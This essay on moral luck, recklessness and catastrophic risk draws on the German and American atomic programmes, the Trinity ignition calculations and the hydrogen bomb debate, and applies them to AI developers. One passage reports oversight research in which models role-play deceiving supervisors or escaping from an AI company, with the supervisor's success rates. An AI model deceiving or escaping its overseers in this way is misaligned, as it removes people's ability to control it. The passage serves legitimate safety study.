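The story that the Germans held back reached the public through Robert Jungk's book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956). Much of it depends on a visit that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker made to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. They later said they had hoped Bohr would help persuade physicists on both sides not to build atomic bombs. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), the journalist Thomas Powers went further, arguing that Heisenberg had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. Even some of Heisenberg's defenders reject that. Gottstein writes in *New Insights?* (2006) that Jungk turned a lack of enthusiasm into a secret moral plan, and that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker criticised him for it.

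Bohr remembered the visit differently. After reading Jungk, he drafted a letter telling Heisenberg how much his memory had deceived him, but never sent it, according to Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002). Bohr recalled Heisenberg urging the Danes to co-operate with Germany because it was bound to win, as Physics World reported when the drafts came out. According to the historian of science Gerald Holton, Bohr also wanted to know who in the German government had authorised Heisenberg to raise such a dangerous subject.

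These drafts are not decisive either. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* notes that Bohr wrote all of them at least sixteen years after the event and finished none. According to American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen*, Heisenberg had also warned Jungk that his own memory might deceive him, but Jungk did not print that part of the letter. Nobody disputes that Heisenberg told Bohr that atomic bombs were possible and that Germany had a programme. Walker thinks Heisenberg hoped to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared they would drop atomic bombs on Germany.

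The wartime papers are better evidence than anyone's memory of one conversation. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg had misunderstood the physics of a bomb and had not held back from building one. Walker says that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The Nazi state did not make the industrial effort a bomb required, but Walker thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had.

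Popp and his co-authors sharply disagree with Walker about the scientists. They find that nobody in the project worked out how an atomic bomb would function, whereas Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had done so in Britain within days. The army's review of the project in February 1942 praises plutonium as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical part, based on 140 secret reports, describes no work on it. Popp and his co-authors conclude that the scientists "neither tried nor failed". The disagreement is partly about wording, since one of the three, Cameron Reed, had asked why the programme "failed so spectacularly" in his 2025 review *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*.

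The physicists most likely judged that a bomb would take too long and cost too much to build during the war, told the government so, and were mostly relieved. There is no good evidence that they collectively refused to build a bomb, and no minister ordered them to build one. Some of them may have deliberately kept their distance from a brutal regime, but Popp and colleagues say we will never know.

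### The problem of moral luck

The Germans owed their clean record largely to things they did not control, such as the army's priorities and the cost of separating uranium. Luck affected the Americans too. A physicist who joined in 1943 to deter Hitler had no say in how President Truman used the bomb in 1945. Walker also finds it hard to imagine an American bomb by the summer of 1945 without credible reports of German work. On his view, the German programme helped to bring about Hiroshima because other people feared it, even though it was small and produced no weapon.

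The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out the general problem of moral luck in a pair of articles in the 1970s. Most of us accept that we can fairly judge people only for what depends on factors under their control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the control principle. By this principle, we should not judge one person more harshly than another if they differ only in things beyond their control.

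Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both sets of brakes fail. One driver hits and kills a child, while the other rolls to a stop on an empty road. They were equally careless, and neither controlled whether a child was in the road, but almost everyone blames the first driver more.

Nagel called this resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out. He also described circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations a person faces. His example is a man who collaborates with the Nazis in Germany but would have led a harmless life if his firm had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Frisch and Peierls also faced different circumstances from the members of the Uranium Club, though they had learned physics from many of the same teachers. Both came from Jewish families and had no future in Hitler's Germany. If the regime had let them stay and work, they might have explained the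 bomb to the German army.

Nagel also saw luck in a person's character and in the causes of each choice. Setting aside everything that depends on any kind of luck would leave almost nothing to judge, and he suspected that the problem has no solution.

Williams's main example concerns justification rather than blame. A loosely fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti before he can know whether he has the talent to become a great artist. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, and that even then the family would still have a complaint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* summarizes his conclusion as a choice between two claims, that moral value sometimes depends on luck or that it is not the supreme kind of value.

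### Fault and what one must answer for

One way to save the control principle is to say that outcomes only reveal fault. We can rarely see how careless a driver was, so we take a child's death as a sign that he was more careless than a driver who hit no one. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery support this. When they showed people two stories that differed only in the outcome, most people blamed both agents equally. People who read only one story blamed the agent more if the story ended in harm, almost entirely because they also thought the agent more negligent. We see each historical case only once, so we may be making the same mistake when we infer scruples from the absence of a German bomb, even though the army's priorities explain that absence well enough.

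Michael Zimmerman replies that outcomes change what people must answer for, but not how bad they were. On his view, the driver who kills the child is responsible for a death and the other driver is not, but they are equally to blame. Michael Moore disagrees, pointing out that we resent people more when they actually do harm, and feel guiltier when we have done it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. Matt Talbert answers views like Moore's with a case in which two assassins shoot the same victim at once. Whether each assassin contributed more to the death if one bullet would have been enough, or if it took both, depends on one's theory of causation, but we don't need such a theory to judge how wicked they are.

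Zimmerman's distinction is persuasive for outcomes but less so for circumstances. He holds that the man in Argentina is as blameworthy as the collaborator if he would have done the same in Germany, even though there is nothing he is to blame for. Nathan Hanna, a critic, imagines a woman who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the character to resist a tyrant. It seems wrong to blame her as much as a real collaborator when she will never face that choice. It would be equally wrong to blame American physicists for what they might have done in Berlin.

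On this view, the American builders are responsible for more than the Germans because their work killed people, but that does not make them worse people. Heisenberg told the leaders of a murderous state about an explosive of unimaginable power, partly to keep his research going, and he deserves no credit for the fact that they did not order a bomb. A physicist who went to Los Alamos to deter Hitler had a much better reason for his work. If Weizsäcker did hold back on principle, he deserves credit that Bagge does not. None of this excuses the bombing. The people who ordered it intended the result, so they could not blame the deaths on bad luck.

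Hahn was distressed by Hiroshima and felt responsible for it, although he had discovered fission through pure research and was not at fault. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels, and a bystander does not, when the driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It may include a wish to make amends. Susan Wolf argues that it is a virtue to take more responsibility for the results of one's actions than justice requires. By that standard, Hahn's sense of responsibility was admirable.

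### When no one is left to judge

The founder of the invented AI company adds 5 percentage points of risk through her own system. If we ignore the other builders, then in 100 imagined worlds where she makes the same choice, her system kills everyone in five and does no harm in the other 95. She was equally at fault in all 100, if she was at fault at all, because she did the same thing in each.

In the five worlds where the system causes extinction, nobody survives to judge the founder. Everyone who can judge her lives in one of the other 95, where her system hurt nobody. If the risk had been 50 percentage points instead of 5, only 50 worlds would still contain judges, but they would see the same harmless outcome. People who judge by outcomes would therefore acquit her however large the risk had been. Courts and insurers can correct this mistake for ordinary carelessness, because they learn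 from crashes how dangerous bad brakes are. They couldn't learn the risk of extinction this way, because nobody would survive one to learn from it.

Henning Jensen thinks the two careless drivers are equally culpable, but he defends blaming the one who hits the child more harshly on practical grounds. Everyone takes some risks, and people could not live with full blame for all of them. Waiting until harm occurs before blaming people severely is sensible for driving, but it fails for a risk of extinction, because no one would be left to blame or be blamed.

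Some developers may hope that success will justify them, as it might have justified Gauguin. If AI cures diseases and no disaster follows, people will be glad that someone built it. They could still think the builder had no right to take the risk, just as a child can be glad to get home safely and still be angry that her father drove drunk. Gerlach said at Farm Hall that if Germany had had a war-winning weapon, it would have been in the right. But victory would not have made the Nazis right, even if it had let them write the history books. The future can vindicate a developer only if she turns out to be lucky.

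Most possible AI disasters would leave survivors. As with other accidents, the company involved would unfairly take all the blame, while rivals that ran the same risk may conclude that their own methods are safe.

### What can be judged beforehand

David Enoch offers a better model for judging such a choice. In the last seconds of a tied basketball game, a coach must decide which player takes the final shot. Before the ball reaches the basket, we can say whether she chose well given the odds. Enoch thinks we can judge moral choices the same way.

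The coach, however, knows how often each player scores, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. An outsider cannot check whether the founder's risk is 5 points, but he can ask how she reached that figure, whether she showed her reasoning to people with no stake in the company, and what she did when they disagreed. If she knows the risk is serious and carries on, he can also judge whether she is being reckless before anyone is hurt. The careless driver was fully at fault as soon as he failed to have his brakes checked, and a company's neglect of its safety tests is just as visible before any harm occurs.

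Her beliefs about her rivals can also be examined. The Allied scientists feared a German bomb, but German physicists kept publishing throughout the war, and Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays. Peierls read the German journals in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer read a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, though he warned that it might be a deception. This was not proof, and a cautious government could reasonably have kept going. Still, someone who justifies building a weapon entirely by what a rival is doing has a duty to check what the rival is doing. An AI developer can likewise find out whether other companies copy her safety methods, and whether they speed up when she releases a new model.

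Judging beforehand is of little use unless somebody can act on the judgment in time. The law already does this for drivers, who can lose their licences for failing a breath test even if they have hit nobody and have always got home safely before.

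## Whether the first bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the standard of recklessness

Drink-driving laws treat taking a risk as a wrong in itself. In 1942 some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb considered a far greater risk, that the explosion could set fire to the air and kill everyone on Earth. They concluded before testing the bomb that the air would not burn, and they were right. An AI developer who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has no such reassurance. Whether he is reckless depends on what he knows, how large the risk is and how good his reason is for taking it.

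### Teller's question

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. About eight physicists meeting at Berkeley had been considering a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release still more energy. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air react too, the reaction might spread around the world.

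Oppenheimer thought this a "terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, then his superior. Bethe meanwhile worked out how often two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react, given that their electric charges push them apart. He found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski redo the work in much more detail at Los Alamos.

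Before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe said Fermi was only trying to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that morning that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

### What the physicists calculated

Konopinski, Teller and C. Marvin set out the full argument in April 1946 in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602). They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy, because the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The losses come mainly from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry the energy away instead of keeping the air hot.

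Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger. Even in their most pessimistic version, in which nuclei reacted every time they touched, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The report calls this shrinking margin disquieting.

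No bomb could have brought the air close to that temperature. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, which would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb fissioned about one kilogram of its uranium. Losses would be even greater in a fireball large enough to sustain the reaction, because escaping X-rays would also take energy from the electrons through an effect that Compton himself had discovered in the 1920s.

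Writing for general readers a month earlier, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, a hundred-thousandth of the temperature at which the safety margin was smallest. He also compared the bomb with the stars, whose centres reach about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water. Even carbon, one of the more reactive of these elements, would take several million years to burn up in the sun. He concluded that the bombs of the day were safe "by enormous margins", but that any greatly improved bomb would need a new calculation before a test.

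LA-602 ends less confidently, saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites this sentence as evidence that the people in charge of Trinity did not know the test was safe. But the report came nine months after Trinity, so it cannot show what they knew at the time. Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. His public statements became firmer over the years, though perhaps only because he grew less patient with the question. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he said there was "no chance whatever".

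### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Compton said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In PJ Media's version (2025), he told Oppenheimer that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. In Horgan's, he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls the story apocryphal and puts the figure at three in 100,000, ten times larger than PJ Media's.

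Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. The physics also gives reason to doubt the figure of three in a million. Physicists can work out whether the air will burn by comparing energy gained with energy lost, but that comparison does not give odds. To arrive at three in a million, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the physicists were wrong, and LA-602 contains no such estimate. The number may have been Compton's own guess, or Buck's way of describing a very small chance.

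If Compton did set the limit at three in a million, it allowed for roughly 7,000 expected deaths, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. That risk might have been acceptable to stop Hitler. But Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, and the risk Compton had weighed against Nazi slavery then needed a new justification, as did Rotblat's work on the bomb.

### When the calculation may be wrong

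A physicist who calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that his argument contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the report claims.

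The same method applies to Compton's figure, though the numbers used here for the chance of error are invented. Suppose the argument put the chance of igniting the air at three in a million, but there was one chance in 1,000 that the argument was badly flawed, and if it was, the chance of ignition was one in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds ten in a million (1/1,000 × 1/100). The total is about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit, and most of it comes from the possibility of a flaw rather than from the odds he was supposedly given.

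One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract one to ten of every 1,000 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of cases. The flaw may be in the arithmetic, the theory, or the model, which is the simplified picture of the situation that scientists apply the theory to.

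In designing the Castle Bravo test, some of the world's best weapons scientists left an important reaction out of their model, though they knew the problem was dangerous. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted and supplied a large part of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

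Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. An error of that size would not have set the air on fire in 1945, because the air around the first bomb was 100,000 times too cool. A good safety argument leaves room for large errors, as this one did. Bethe also had evidence from the stars, which did not depend on the same calculations, although he admitted that astronomers' figures for the temperature inside a star relied on theory too. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments because the conclusion can be wrong only if all of them fail.

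A later safety analysis, done before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

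This reasoning doesn't forbid every act that can't be proved safe, because with nitrogen there was a known reaction to worry about. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world either, but Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has any idea how it might do so, and that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal.

Correcting for possible errors in the reasoning matters most when the stated risk is tiny. A developer who puts the risk at 10% has already conceded that it is large, and a small chance of error might raise the estimate only to 10.001%. But a company that claimed its next system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have to show that its argument was almost certainly sound.

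### Recklessness in law

The American and English legal definitions of recklessness are useful even for judging people who will never face a court. Many American states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". His disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and the circumstances known to him.

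England's leading case is *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting them to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted the boys because the law then treated a person as reckless if he ignored a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions, holding that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. Unlike the Model Penal Code, the English test does not require the risk to be substantial.

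Past Paper Hero's *Commonwealth v. Malone* summarises a Pennsylvania case that shows how seriously the law can treat recklessness. James Malone, 17, suggested a game of "Russian poker" to William Long, 13, who agreed. Malone pointed a revolver holding one cartridge at Long and pulled the trigger three times, killing him on the third. Malone said he had loaded the gun so that it would not fire and that he had meant no harm. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and he received a sentence of five to ten years.

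In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a defendant who had pulled the trigger of a five-chamber gun three times. The court put the chance of a shot at 60% or more. It held that a killing can be murder even if the killer did not specifically intend a death, and that malice can consist of an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects".

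Someone died in Malone's case, but recklessness can be a crime even when no one is hurt. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, and it specifically refers to pointing a gun at someone.

### What the developer knows

Prosecutors usually have to infer what a defendant was thinking, but a developer who says publicly that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has already stated his view of the risk. He might answer that 10% is the risk from the whole industry, and that legal recklessness depends on the risk from his own conduct. For the founder in the invented example, that risk would be 5 percentage points, and for one of her engineers it might be too small to measure. He might add that the systems he is training now cannot cause human extinction, so he is not yet taking the risk he describes. That is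 a fair point about his current work, but it would be less convincing from someone whose job is to build the systems he fears.

Recklessness depends heavily on awareness of the risk, so two people can do the same thing and only one of them be reckless. Bethe was certain at Trinity that the air would not burn, so he was not consciously taking that risk, and his certainty rested on calculations that other physicists could check. According to Bethe, Compton never saw those calculations and went on worrying. If that is true, and if Buck quoted Compton correctly, Compton supported a test that he thought had a small chance of ending the world. That would make him closer to reckless than Bethe, although the danger he feared did not exist.

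The same rule makes it legally safer not to think about the danger. The boys in *R v G* escaped conviction because they had not seen the risk. A developer who sincerely believes that talk of extinction is nonsense is not reckless about extinction under either test, while a colleague who takes the danger seriously may be. The Model Penal Code partly addresses this by treating people as negligent if they should have noticed a substantial risk, but negligence is a lesser fault and many crimes require more. The moral difference is smaller, because someone who avoids looking into a danger for fear of what they might find is hardly better than someone who looks into it and carries on.

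### How large a risk is too large

Neither the Code nor the English courts set a percentage at which a risk becomes reckless. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient who will otherwise die, but nobody may take a 1% risk of killing a stranger for fun. In Häggström's example, any sane passenger would refuse a taxi driver's offer to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

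A 10% chance of extinction is enormous by ordinary standards. In a world of eight billion people, it amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A developer responsible for only a ten-thousandth of that risk would still account for 80,000 of them. Engels and colleagues cite much stricter safety limits. American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, which is a hundred times higher, and extinction would be far worse than a damaged reactor core.

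The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. His term for the highest risk a person would accept is their "Faust parameter". Häggström warns that a company cannot apply such a limit separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

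Häggström does not want to ban a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone merely because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, since philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of vast harms. A developer who puts the risk at 10% can't use that disagreement as a defense, because 10% is not a tiny chance.

### Whether lowering the total risk is a justification

A developer who believes the risk-reduction argument would say that his work makes people safer. His beliefs about the facts count under both legal tests, since each refers to the circumstances known to him, but his opinion about what is reasonable does not decide whether he is reckless. A father who speeds to hospital with an unconscious child may be justified even if the child turns out only to have fainted. But if he speeds because he thinks being on time matters more than other people's safety, he is reckless, even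 though he is just as sincere.

The founder in the invented example believes two factual claims, that her rivals are careless and that they will copy her safety methods. She also believes the moral claim that lowering the total risk by 2 points entitles her to create 5 points of her own. However sincerely she believes this, other people may judge it for themselves.

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code also provides a general defence for people who break the law because they believe it necessary to avoid a greater harm. The defence fails against a charge of recklessness if the person recklessly helped to create the emergency or recklessly misjudged the need to act. Both exceptions could apply to an AI company. If the company sped up the race, it helped to create the emergency it cites in its defence. And if the founder never questioned her estimate of how much she reduces the risk from her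 rivals, she may have been reckless in concluding that her company was needed.

Sincerity does affect how much blame she deserves. Malone's act was "uncalled-for" because it served no purpose beyond the game. Someone who takes a risk to protect people is not callous in the same way, even if she is wrong about the odds. But good intentions show only that she cares about the people she endangers, and those people still need to know whether she has judged the danger correctly.

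In a criminal trial, a jury would decide whether taking a risk was reckless, but no trial could follow an extinction. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would make the company pay extra damages for the larger risk it took. This could work if smaller accidents come first and resemble the disaster people fear.

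Lawmakers can also step in earlier. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California's governor signed in September 2025, required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It let them choose their own thresholds and did not set a maximum risk, so the companies still decided how much risk was acceptable. Häggström thinks developers should have to prove a system safe before releasing it. Regulators treat new medicines this way, and it seems right when one side has both the information and the profits.

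### The consent of the people at risk

Häggström's taxi driver asks his passengers for consent, but nobody asked the public before the Trinity test, and asking would have revealed the secret of the bomb. AI companies have not asked either, and they cannot give secrecy as the reason because their work is public knowledge. Using a chatbot does not mean agreeing to a risk of extinction, and people who never use one face the same risk.

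But individual consent cannot be the standard, because if every person could veto a project that put them at risk, nobody could build a power station or an airport. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that AI needs collective consent instead, through elections in which voters understand the danger and the parties campaign on it. He thinks no country has come close to this.

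A builder might reply that people would agree if they understood the choice, since anyone would prefer an 18% risk of disaster to a 20% one. People who believed her figures would agree, but she produced those figures herself, and people who doubted them might prefer a law that stopped both her and her rivals. Even real consent doesn't always excuse the person who creates the risk, since Malone was guilty of murder although Long had agreed to play his game.

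### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark has proposed that AI companies follow the physicists' example by calculating the "Compton constant", which his paper with Engels and colleagues defines as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He said his own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would be more willing to agree on rules.

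Engels and colleagues tried to measure part of this risk by testing how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They had models play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against an opponent rated 400 Elo points higher. In chess, which uses the same scale, a gap that size gives the weaker player about one chance in eleven. The estimates ranged from 9.4%, in a simulated escape from an AI company, to 51.7%, in a debate where a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The researchers give no overall value for the Compton constant, and they acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real supervision and that the models were only playing roles.

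The physicists had an easier problem than AI developers do. Bethe knew which reaction to fear and had a well-tested theory of how nuclei behave, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. The formula for mistaken arguments shows how this can affect a risk estimate. Suppose a company publishes a 1% chance of losing control, but there is an even chance that its argument omits something important and the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 5.5%, more than five times the published figure.

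A company would also want its risk estimate to be low, and Ord and colleagues warn that researchers who hope for a particular answer tend to find it. Outsiders would therefore have to check the work. They could do as LA-602 did and assume the worst wherever evidence is lacking. A judge with no training in AI could still ask how likely the company's estimate is to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises that question about colliders, whose risk one physicist described as below one in 10<sup>40</sup>.

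Under current recklessness law, a company that calculated its Compton constant would create evidence that it knew the risk, while a rival that never did the calculation could plead ignorance. If the law required every developer to do the calculation, no company would gain by avoiding it.

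## American physicists and the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 the US government's senior nuclear advisers recommended against building a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them three months later. Hans Bethe, whose calculations had shown that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the air, condemned the hydrogen bomb in print and then helped to build it. One of his reasons was that somebody else would do the work if he refused. Many people who build dangerous technologies say the same. The hydrogen bomb is a good case for checking this claim, because the dates of the American and Soviet tests give some idea of what a refusal would have changed.

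### The advisers' report

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear work. According to Time's *The Atom*, he sent the Commission's chairman a memo on 5 October urging an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, what to do. Eight of the committee's nine members, including Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, met in Washington at the end of October.

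None of the eight members would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, but they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) favoured producing more bomb material, adapting atomic weapons for the battlefield and continuing work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

Some of their objections to the Super were technical. Nobody knew whether the existing design would work, and the only way to find out was to build a bomb and explode it. They still put the chance of success within five years at better than even. They also could not say whether the Super would do more damage for the money than ordinary atomic bombs.

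They also doubted that the United States needed the Super. They argued that the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet attack with a Super, that building one would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that owning one would turn world opinion against the United States.

The moral objection was that using a Super would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". It could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of the day, and its makers could increase its power without limit by adding fuel. It would devastate hundreds of square miles, far more than any military target covers. Six members, including Oppenheimer, warned in an annex that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and argued that nobody should ever produce one. They hoped an American refusal would set an example and put some limit on total war.

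Fermi and Rabi signed a separate annex in stronger terms. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", because its destructive power had no limit and so its very existence endangered humanity. They wanted Truman to announce that starting to develop it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles". But unlike the majority, they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought inspectors would not be essential, because the United States could probably detect a test from a distance and could retaliate with atomic bombs against any country that broke its pledge.

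The annex calls the hydrogen bomb evil in any light but makes giving it up conditional, which seems odd. It makes more sense as an objection to building the bomb first, since introducing a weapon is worse than responding to one. Fermi testified in 1954 that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born". Polenberg (2002) uses this line to introduce Fermi's testimony in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

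A better design would remove the technical objection to the hydrogen bomb, and a Soviet hydrogen bomb might weaken the strategic objection, but the weapon would be just as indiscriminate.

### The case for building

The Commission split three to two. In November, its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building the weapon at that time. Smyth pointed out that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls, and to build the bomb if that failed.

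Two weeks later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, gave his own reasons. He thought the Soviets could make the weapon and might have started years earlier, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He argued that if the United States renounced the Super, the Soviet Union could easily become the only country to have it, and the Kremlin would not believe the renunciation anyway. If the Americans later changed their minds, the Soviets might take that as a sign of hostile intent. Strauss also reminded Truman that a scientific panel in 1945, whose members included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had recommended research on fusion weapons.

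The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised the same week that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. Edward Teller, who had championed the Super since 1942, had made a similar argument in a 1945 letter to Fermi. If the weapon was possible, Teller wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and Americans could only delay it by some years (quoted in Galison and Bernstein, *In any light*). He also thought that international control would be more stable once everyone understood how bad unrestrained competition could become. Oppenheimer had used much the same reasoning to keep Robert Wilson at work on the atomic bomb.

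As the advocates argued, a world in which only Stalin had hydrogen bombs might well have been more dangerous than one in which both sides had them. But before deciding, the United States could have offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, and it never did. Stalin would probably have refused, judging by the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, cited in *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005). Bethe still thought the offer worth making, because a refusal would have embarrassed the Soviets abroad and made American scientists more willing to help.

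On 31 January 1950, Truman said he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he ordered the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible.

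### Bethe's change of course

Teller had asked Bethe in October 1949 to return to Los Alamos full time. Bethe recalled his "greatest misgivings" in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, which he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982. He discussed the offer with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, decided that even winning a war with such weapons would leave a world not worth having, and turned Teller down.

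Truman's decision barred officials from discussing the matter further, but Bethe, a professor at Cornell, was free to speak. In April 1950 he published *The Hydrogen Bomb* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would wreck almost every building within ten miles, and that its flash could kill at 20 miles or more. He agreed that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but he thought a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy both. He argued that America's real quarrel with the Soviet Union was over its methods, such as labour camps and broken treaties, and that winning by mass slaughter would mean giving up what America was defending. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*, the only justification he accepted for having the bomb was to prevent its use. This exception would matter later because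 anyone who wanted to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb could rely on it.

Around the same time Bethe visited Los Alamos and defended the advisers' position. Almost everyone he met there was hostile to it.

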